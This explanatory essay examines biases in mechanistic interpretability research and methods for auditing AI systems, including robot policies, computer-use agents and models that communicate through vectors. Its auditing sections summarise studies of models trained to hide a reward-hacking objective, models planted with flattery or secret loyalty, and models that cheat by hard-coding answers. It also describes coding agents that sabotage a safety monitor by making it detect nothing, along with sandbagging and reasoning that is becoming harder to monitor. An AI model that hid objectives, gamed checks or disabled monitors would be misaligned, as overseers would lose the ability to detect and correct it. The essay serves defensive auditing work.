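Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to work out the algorithms inside networks. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of this work up to then concerned convolutional image networks, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. All of these take in pictures or text.

That is an expert judgement, and there seems to be no available count of papers, tools or released autoencoders by kind of input. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, set out to record each study's architecture, technique, code and model size, but not its kind of input. Other specialists agree about which way the research leans, though. Häon and colleagues noted in 2025 that there had been relatively little work on robotics, and *Do Audio-Visual Large Language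 Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes the field as well established for text-only models but "nascent" for models that combine text with other inputs.

Counts of studies by data type give mixed evidence, and they cover explainable AI more broadly, which mostly explains single decisions rather than a network's internals. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 35 studies that used tables, 27 that used images, 12 with time series, 8 with video, 7 with graphs, 4 with text and 1 with audio. People don't perceive a table of blood results the way they perceive a photograph, so the choice of data in healthcare seems to depend on what hospitals have. But *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 18 percent of the pain-recognition studies it reviewed tried to interpret their models,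 and that every one of these used pictures of faces. This is weaker evidence of a preference for perceptible data if most of the reviewed studies used faces anyway.

Researchers also favour some text models over others. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of work on grammar, reports that 30 percent of the results concerned BERT alone, and 58 percent concerned BERT or its variants. People can read the inputs of any text model, so perception can't explain this preference. The review attributes it to BERT's early release, good performance and suitability for many questions. Similar reasons might explain why researchers study text more than joint angles. The review also found that 66 percent of the studies covered only models of a single language, nearly always English. Perception may play some part in this, because a researcher has to be able to read the passages.

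Researchers therefore do neglect other inputs, but we don't know how much, and convenience could explain the neglect just as well as perception does.

### What counts as success

A sparse autoencoder's loss does not refer to human concepts, but people choose the strength of its sparsity penalty. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice as a balance between interpretable features and accurate reconstruction of the network's activations. If researchers choose the setting whose features look most sensible to them, they select for human concepts.

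Suppose a layer represents 100 things, and people have names for 40 of them. One autoencoder finds 35 of the named things and 15 of the others, for a total of 50. A second finds 25 of the named things and 45 of the others, for a total of 70. A researcher who scores autoencoders by the share of their features with a clear name will keep the first, which scores 70 percent, over the second, which scores 36 percent, even though the second found more. The same preference can affect which training methods other researchers adopt.

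Common definitions of success have the same effect. Shu and colleagues say the goal of explaining a feature is to find a set of words that represents its meaning. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature interpretable if its values match the presence or absence of a single concept, and defines a concept as something that a description in ordinary language can capture. Under these definitions, a feature that follows a regular pattern counts as a failure if the pattern has no short description.

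Researchers who trace circuits also choose tasks that are simple to define. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Attempts to trace arbitrary circuits have been less successful, so the published successes make the work look easier than it is.

These habits very plausibly favour human concepts, because the preference is part of how researchers evaluate their results. But no study appears to have measured how many orderly features researchers discard as a result. Measures such as loss recovered also work against the bias, because they depend on how accurate a reconstruction is, whatever its features mean.

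Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. They cite poor results on concepts chosen in advance. In 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than probes, which are classifiers trained on the language model's own activations. Asking a model to mention a concept also worked better than steering it with a feature. By contrast, autoencoders have helped researchers list concepts that predict which headlines people click on. A probe can't produce such a list, because someone has to choose a concept before training it.

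This is a good answer to the worry that researchers find only what they were looking for, but it doesn't remove the preference for named concepts. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher couldn't have specified the concept beforehand. The concept itself may be familiar, such as surprise, which a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. AlphaZero's chess concepts are a better example of concepts that are new to people, and the grandmasters learned those from positions rather than descriptions.

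### Patterns in photographs that people do not notice

An image network can also use patterns that people overlook, even though every pixel is on the screen. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, the subtly altered inputs used in adversarial training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes fool networks by altering patterns that help to predict the right answer.

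They use "feature" for any function f that turns an image x into a number. Let the label y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if, on average, it agrees with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

For example, a feature for ear shape might have an average agreement of 0.8, and small changes can lower it only to 0.7. A feature for some faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.5, but small changes can lower it to −0.4. Both features help on ordinary photographs, but an opponent can make the texture feature point to the wrong animal.

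To test whether networks can learn from the fragile features alone, Ilyas and colleagues picked another class at random for each photograph in a collection, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the photograph as the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the altered photographs look ordinary but wrongly labelled. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

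In a harder version, they gave all the images in each class the label of one other class, so that every dog was labelled a cat. Learning from the visible shapes would then lead the network to the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of unaltered photographs that each network classified correctly.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with fewer, broader classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
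| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. An early reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the random version could also leak a little information through robust features. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed version rules this out, because robust features there would lower the score.

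Medical images also contain such patterns. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five collections. On one set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.2 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Later work gives reasons to doubt that these two goals always conflict.

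In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures made to contain only robust or only fragile features. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without labels, then compared each method's accuracy with what it achieved on natural images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79 percent of that accuracy with every method, while those trained on fragile features kept as little as 31 percent with one method. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile features as shortcuts for a particular kind of training. An auditor would still need to know about a shortcut if the network in use had learned it.

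Adversarial changes to an input might look like noise because they combine many features that would each make sense alone. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace adversarial examples to features with overlapping directions. If a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others, activating each of the others by only 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to it. In small artificial networks, more superposition made adversarial attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from real image networks was only indirect. Autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately.

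Both accounts may be partly right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data with a known list of features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the fragile ones, so it had fewer features to store.

People may be able to perceive these patterns at least partly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of the images.

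This research shows that perceivable inputs can contain useful patterns that people overlook, but it doesn't settle whether the features behind those patterns are unreadable. It does reveal a cost of choosing networks because they are easy to read. Adversarial training makes an image network's metamers much easier to recognise, but on the tissue images Mouton and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 76.1 percent. Someone who studies only the adversarially trained network will miss part of what the ordinary one uses. (The adversarially trained network did better on blurred or otherwise degraded images, with 45.8 percent against 24.9.)

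### What researchers publish

Papers usually illustrate a dictionary with a handful of features that have clear names. For example, Peng and colleagues show features for protests, the Byzantine Empire and people called Katie or Kathryn. A table that matches features to concepts can hardly include features that match no concept, but readers may take the examples as typical. If one feature in ten had a clear name, the chance that five features picked at random would all have clear names would be 1 in 100,000.

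Failed explanations can go unreported in the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that researchers who trace a circuit go through several rounds of guessing and testing, but their papers rarely show more than the final description.

Some researchers do publish the failures. In the study of callers' voices, most features matched nothing obvious in the sound, and several studies of biological networks give the share of features without labels. Nobody seems to have compared the features shown in papers with the full dictionaries they came from, so the claim that selective reporting makes networks look more readable is mostly untested. Readers could easily check it if papers also printed a random sample of features.

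A clear name can also be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues describe neurons, and combinations of neurons, that seem to stand for one simple concept but respond to something far more complex. When people looked at the sentences that most activated a given direction in BERT, they found very different meanings depending on which dataset the sentences came from. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that the examples that most activate a direction often suggest a plausible meaning even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily.

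This happens partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to sports results, recipes and legal warnings. In a collection of news, the ten strongest sentences might all be sports results, and in a collection of household advice they might all be recipes. A reader who saw either list would conclude that the neuron responds to only one kind of text. The geometry of BERT's activations also contributes. If similar sentences lie close together, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other.

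This illusion is especially dangerous with perceivable inputs, because people are quick to notice resemblances. Someone looking at ten lists of joint angles would probably see no pattern, so they wouldn't be misled by a false one. The study covered only BERT, and newer methods have better safeguards, such as writing new text from a neuron's description and checking whether that text activates the neuron. But a convincing set of top examples is still weak evidence that a neuron has been named correctly.

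### Whether other inputs need their own methods

Some researchers think that concentrating on language is sensible rather than biased. They argue that interpretability has yet to prove useful in practice on any kind of data, so the field should make it work on one kind before studying the others. In their view, a method that solved the problem for text would probably need only modest changes for images. They also argue that if the most dangerous systems turn out to be built around language models, those are the models it matters most to understand.

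The opposing argument is that text is an unusually easy case. People have already divided the world into words, so researchers who study text start with a list of likely concepts and may overlook anything that isn't on it. Pictures come with far fewer ready-made names, so studying them would force researchers to develop ways of handling features that have no names. Image models can also be more convenient to study, since they are often much smaller than language models of similar ability. For a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, the correct output is also known, because it is the original picture, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability for the next word of a sentence.

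Some evidence suggests that tools designed for text work less well on other data. *Prisma* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for image and video networks, reports that autoencoders for GPT-2 use 12 to 74 active features per token, while those for one CLIP image network need more than 500 per image patch to reconstruct activations with similar accuracy. An image patch may contain more information than a text token, but researchers had also adapted the training methods from language, and methods designed for images might need fewer features. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) adds that some layers mix several kinds of input so thoroughly that changing the activations for one can affect the others unpredictably.

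Sparse autoencoders have nevertheless found features in networks for speech, proteins, weather and robot control, so the basic method works in those domains too. The tests of an autoencoder's quality are less reliable there, since a robot can still fail when its policy's activations are replaced with a nearly perfect reconstruction.

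## Auditing agents that act through interfaces humans cannot perceive

Researchers can choose to study networks that are easy to read, but auditors have to examine whatever system someone wants to use. They look for hidden or unintended behaviour before the system goes into use. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish auditing from monitoring during use and from investigating incidents afterwards.

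### What an audit of internals must establish

An auditor who relies on a network's internals has to establish what a variable stands for. If a feature in a robot policy is active whenever the gripper closes on a cup, it could stand for the decision to close, the sight of the cup or contact with it. The auditor needs recordings that separate these possibilities, such as ones in which the gripper closes on nothing.

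The auditor also has to show that the feature causes the behaviour. The feature might only register that the gripper has closed, in which case turning it up wouldn't make the gripper close. The auditor can test this by changing the feature and comparing the effect with that of equally large changes to other features.

An audit also needs an estimate of how much it left out. An autoencoder might explain 80 percent of the variance in one layer, and the auditor might have tested names for a quarter of its features. A dangerous behavior could depend on the unexplained 20 percent, on a feature without a tested name or on a layer nobody inspected. Without such an estimate, an audit can still reveal problems, but it can't give much assurance that there are none.

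### The audit of a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested auditors on a language model with a planted objective. One team trained the model to exploit 52 fictional biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. One of these biases was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed.

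Text helped auditors at almost every step. They could question such a model, read its training documents, and ask it for a recipe to see whether it included chocolate. *Diff Mining* (2026) used differences in token scores to find what training had changed in this model. The top tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which point to particular biases, and "AI", the subject that all the biases share. A list of changed motor commands would not give auditors such clues, even if it were equally accurate.

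AI agents have since played the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools won 13 percent of the time, or 42 percent when many copies pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training passages by their meaning, were key to winning. For robots, the closest counterpart to semantic search is the feature for failed grasps in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*. Once researchers had recognised a failed grasp on video, they used the feature to find similar moments in the training recordings.

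Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the tested model. Success rose to 58.0 percent with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many openings for the tested model to continue as raw text. Tools that inspect activations helped with some models, but on average they slightly lowered success on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

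A readable feature helps only if the investigator knows how to use it. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance led the investigator to ask one model about AI policy, and the investigator found that model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the features. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might make better use of the same features.

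The most successful tools made the target model write text, which a motor policy can't do. Auditors could instead start a simulated robot halfway through thousands of different movements and watch how it continues. They would still need internal tools for anything the robot's movements don't reveal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that won't tell users their gender, even though its activations strongly indicate "female". But the logit lens, one of the tools that revealed this, needs an output vocabulary.

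*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately underperform, warns that auditing games don't provide quantitative guarantees. It also points out that if a method looks promising once researchers know which models are faulty, that is not strong evidence that it would have found them in a blind test. The same caution applies when someone labels a feature in a robot's network after watching the robot fail.

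### Screens and program calls

An agent that operates a computer typically receives screenshots and outputs clicks and keystrokes. People can see the screenshots, and a program can mark a click at position (812, 440) with a dot on the screenshot. What the click did is harder to establish, because the same button might save a draft or send a payment, and the effect may occur on a server that no screenshot shows. The auditor therefore needs an event log that pairs every action with the resulting changes to files, accounts and messages. Some agents also read a page's underlying code, which can contain text that visitors never see, so the log should store exactly what the agent received.

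Program calls are usually text, so auditors can read them, but there may be too many to read. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three coding agents to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, so it would run without detecting anything. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher who worked from its reports and transcripts correctly classified all five agents within two hours, but the automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs.

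The automated auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for suspicion and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.09. Auditors should therefore read the most suspicious transcripts as well as the summary. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal sabotage. It also examined behaviour rather than activations.

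A model's visible reasoning is also an interface that humans can read, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is becoming less reliable because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

### Designed molecules

A network that designs proteins outputs a sequence of amino acids. Software can predict the protein's shape, and a database can list similar proteins, but a new design may have no close relatives. The auditor then needs a laboratory to make the protein and measure what it does.

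To test whether a feature for metal binding affects the designs, an auditor could generate 50 proteins with that feature turned up and 50 with a random feature turned up by the same amount. A laboratory would then measure metal binding in all 100 without knowing which group each protein belonged to. The results would be much stronger evidence of the feature's effect than a written label, such as those GPT-5 agents wrote for every feature of one ESMC autoencoder.

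A laboratory measures only the properties someone asks about. A protein could bind its intended target and also bind something harmful that nobody tested. Some designs would be too dangerous to make, so the auditor would have to rely on predictions and comparisons with known hazards. Of all the interfaces here, this one probably makes it hardest to estimate what the audit missed, because each additional property requires another experiment.

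### Messages that consist of vectors

Language models that work in teams usually send each other text. Some newer systems send internal numbers instead, often the KV cache, which a model builds up as it reads so that later tokens can refer back to earlier ones. The receiving model uses the sender's cache as if it had read the text itself. This saves the time spent writing and rereading messages and can improve results. In one setting, the method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) beat text messages in 33 of 36 combinations of models and tasks. But nobody can read such a message directly, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that interpreting it takes extra tools.

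An auditor can start by testing whether the receiver uses what a message contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave the sender four facts pairing made-up names with code words, then asked the receiver which of four names went with a certain word. The receiver could get the answer only from the sender's cache. With the right cache, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered all 1,500 questions correctly. When the sender had seen irrelevant facts instead, the receiver scored 23 to 25 percent, about chance.

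They then gave the receiver a cache from a different question. About 64 percent of its answers matched the correct answer to that other question, compared with 21 to 23 percent with the irrelevant facts. The receiver therefore used the message even when it was misleading.

On standard tests, which the receiver could solve alone, the content of the message mattered much less. The contribution of content is

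$$\tau = \text{accuracy with own cache} - \text{accuracy with another question's cache}$$

On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but τ was only 0.4 points. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from having any properly formed cache, so the 14.7-point drop doesn't show that the message was important. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) likewise concludes that overall scores don't show how such messages work.

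The swap test shows whether the content of a message matters, but not what that content is. An auditor worried about leaked passwords could give the sender a fake password, train a probe to detect it in the cache, and check whether the receiver can repeat it. This works only for information the auditor thinks to plant. The sender could also write a text summary of each message, but the summary might leave out something the vectors contain.

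Auditors need to examine the connection between models as well as each model. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) found that linking unchanged models by vectors made the combined system less safe, even when the training of the links was harmless.

### An alarm for robots that are about to fail

Simulators and video help people interpret motor commands, but they don't show why a policy produced a movement. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misestimated the bowl's position or triggered the grasp too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* introduces MIND, a method that tries to tell such cases apart and to raise an alarm while the robot is still working.

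MIND starts with a list of concepts that the researchers fixed before looking at any features. Some are states, such as "bowl grasped", and others are decisions, such as "gripper closes next". A feature found by a sparse autoencoder can get a concept's name only if the concept is true at least 90 percent of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5 percent of the time when the concept is true. The name counts only if it meets the same standard on new attempts, which for OpenVLA included an unfamiliar task.

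The 5 percent requirement is so lenient that a feature called "bowl grasped" could be inactive in 95 percent of the moments when the robot holds the bowl. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the policy failed to detect the grasp, unless other features with the same name are inactive too.

To test whether the features cause movements, the researchers fixed one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation while a simulated robot worked. For 12 of 14 directions in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. Fixing other features at the same multiple had little effect.

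In π0.5, the robot tended to move in the +x direction when the feature named for that movement was active. But fixing the feature at a high value had the opposite effect, lowering the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent. Probes trained on labels had the same problem, so it wasn't specific to the autoencoder. An engineer who turned this feature up to move the arm away from a person might move it closer.

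**How the alarm works.** For each named feature, MIND records whether it is active now, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on or off. The alarm multiplies each of these numbers z_j by a learned weight w_j and adds up the results. Its score s differs from the average score in successful attempts, s̄, by

$$s-\bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j-\bar{z}_j)$$

where z̄_j is the usual value in successful attempts. Suppose a "bowl grasped" feature is usually active in 40 percent of recent frames, but now in none, and its weight is −5. It adds −5 × (0 − 0.4) = 2 to the score. The alarm goes off if the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row, and a language model then turns the largest contributions into a short explanation.

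The researchers compared this alarm with one that used all of the layer's activations without naming anything. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The table also gives the percentage of successful attempts that triggered a false alarm.

| Policy and task | AUROC, named features | AUROC, all activations | False alarms, named (%) | False alarms, all (%) |
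|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5 | 7 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5 | 7 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3 | 6 |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13 | 13 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 | 13 |

The two alarms are about equally good at separating failures from successes. In the π0.5 simulation, the named version caught 99 percent of failures instead of 95, typically 10 steps after things went wrong instead of 25. But it used decision trees, so the formula above can't divide its score exactly among concepts. On the real robot, both main alarms might be no better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to learn from. The best of several variants chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task.

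The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. For OpenVLA, they were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. In one example, the largest contribution to the alarm, 32 percent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, from which an engineer can learn very little about the cause.

An operator can use an accurate alarm to decide when to stop a robot arm without knowing why the alarm works, just as people use smoke detectors. An alarm that catches 95 percent of failures and rarely interrupts successful work is accurate enough.

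An unexplained alarm is much less useful for deciding whether to approve the robot. MIND's alarm was trained on attempts that failed at their task, so it would treat delivering the box but striking someone on the way as a success unless the training labels counted that as a failure. It can also miss unfamiliar failures. On the cups task, the best variant detected all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, which ended before reaching any state the alarm had learned. Knowing what the alarm responds to would help an auditor predict what it will miss, but MIND's explanations aren't yet reliable enough for this.

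MIND also leaves part of each layer unexamined. At unfamiliar starting positions, OpenVLA's autoencoder for the Spatial tasks left 22.3 percent of the variance unexplained. On the real robot, the autoencoders for the action expert left 43 percent unexplained on the stove task and 31 percent on the cups task. The researchers tested the effects of features only in simulation.

### An audit plan for a warehouse arm

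Suppose a company wants to use an arm that lifts boxes from a conveyor onto shelves while people work nearby. Its policy takes in camera images, joint angles and motor currents, and puts out joint speeds 20 times a second. The company requires the arm's hand to move slower than 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within one metre. The auditor could ask for this evidence:

| Question | Evidence | Result that would block approval |
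|---|---|---|
| Does the arm obey the limit? | Measured speeds and distances in simulated and real tests | Any unexplained violation |
| Does the simulator match the arm? | The same commands, run on both | Differences large enough to hide a violation |
| Which features stand for a nearby person? | Tests with new people, clothing and lighting | A feature that follows something else |
| Do these features slow the arm? | Complete tasks with each feature turned up and down | No effect, or the opposite effect |
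| What did the audit miss? | Tests with the named features removed, and a list of unexamined layers | Important behaviour that nobody can trace |
| Can the auditors find a hidden fault? | A blind test on altered copies of the policy | Auditors who miss the faulty copies |

The auditor should take particular care when naming features for nearby people. Suppose a person appears in 1,000 recorded frames and wears an orange vest in 950 of them, and no vest appears without a person. A feature that detects only vests would have a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 95 percent for "person nearby", and it would easily pass MIND's naming rule. The auditor should therefore test the feature on people without vests and on a vest hanging from a shelf.

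If the feature passes, the auditor can turn it down in the simulator while a person approaches, and the arm should fail to slow. Turning the feature up in an empty aisle should slow the arm. The auditor should run the whole task each time, then repeat the tests on the real arm at low power, with a dummy in place of the person.

Next, the auditor removes every feature that represents people. If the arm still slows for people, the audit has missed another part of the network that detects them. The auditor should also check that the arm still does its job when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

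For the blind test, a separate team would train some copies of the policy to ignore people when the robot carries the heaviest boxes. The auditors would receive these copies mixed with normal ones and try to identify the altered ones. This adapts the hidden-objective game to a robot, with video and force readings in place of conversation.

Even a perfect record in testing leaves some uncertainty. If the arm breaks the limit on a fraction p of approaches, the chance of seeing no violation in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

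$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p\approx 0.001$$

A violation rate just under one in a thousand would therefore still be plausible, and at 500 approaches a day that would mean about one violation every two days. The arm should also have a speed limiter that works independently of the policy, and an alarm like MIND's could add further protection.

### Exact measurements and uncertain names

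Robots could be easier to audit than chatbots because a sensor can measure the speed of an arm to within a small error, whereas people may disagree about whether a sentence is manipulative. A simulator can also replay the same scene with one feature changed. When Grant and colleagues inserted activations from an earlier attempt into π0.5, the arm reached for the object's old position, which anyone could confirm by measuring.

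But measurements cover only the situations tested. To predict behaviour in other situations, an auditor needs to know which variables the policy uses, and the names of features don't reliably show this. The vest detector would look like a person detector until someone appeared without a vest. The +x feature in π0.5 had an accurate name but pushed the arm the wrong way.

AI-written labels also need checking. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, report that 38 percent of labels from one automated tool for language models failed because of factual errors, poor readability and other faults. Labels written by human experts scored 58 percent, compared with 84 percent for the tool's labels and 82 percent for those of an AI agent that could run experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that these scores may be limited in what they can measure, so the low human score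 doesn't prove that the experts understood the features less well.

Auditors of physical systems can test a feature's label without asking another language model to judge it. If a feature is labeled as slowing a robot arm near people, the auditor can turn the feature up and measure the arm's speed. For now, labeled features are best used to choose which situations to test. Approval should depend on the measured results and on safeguards that work even if every label is wrong.
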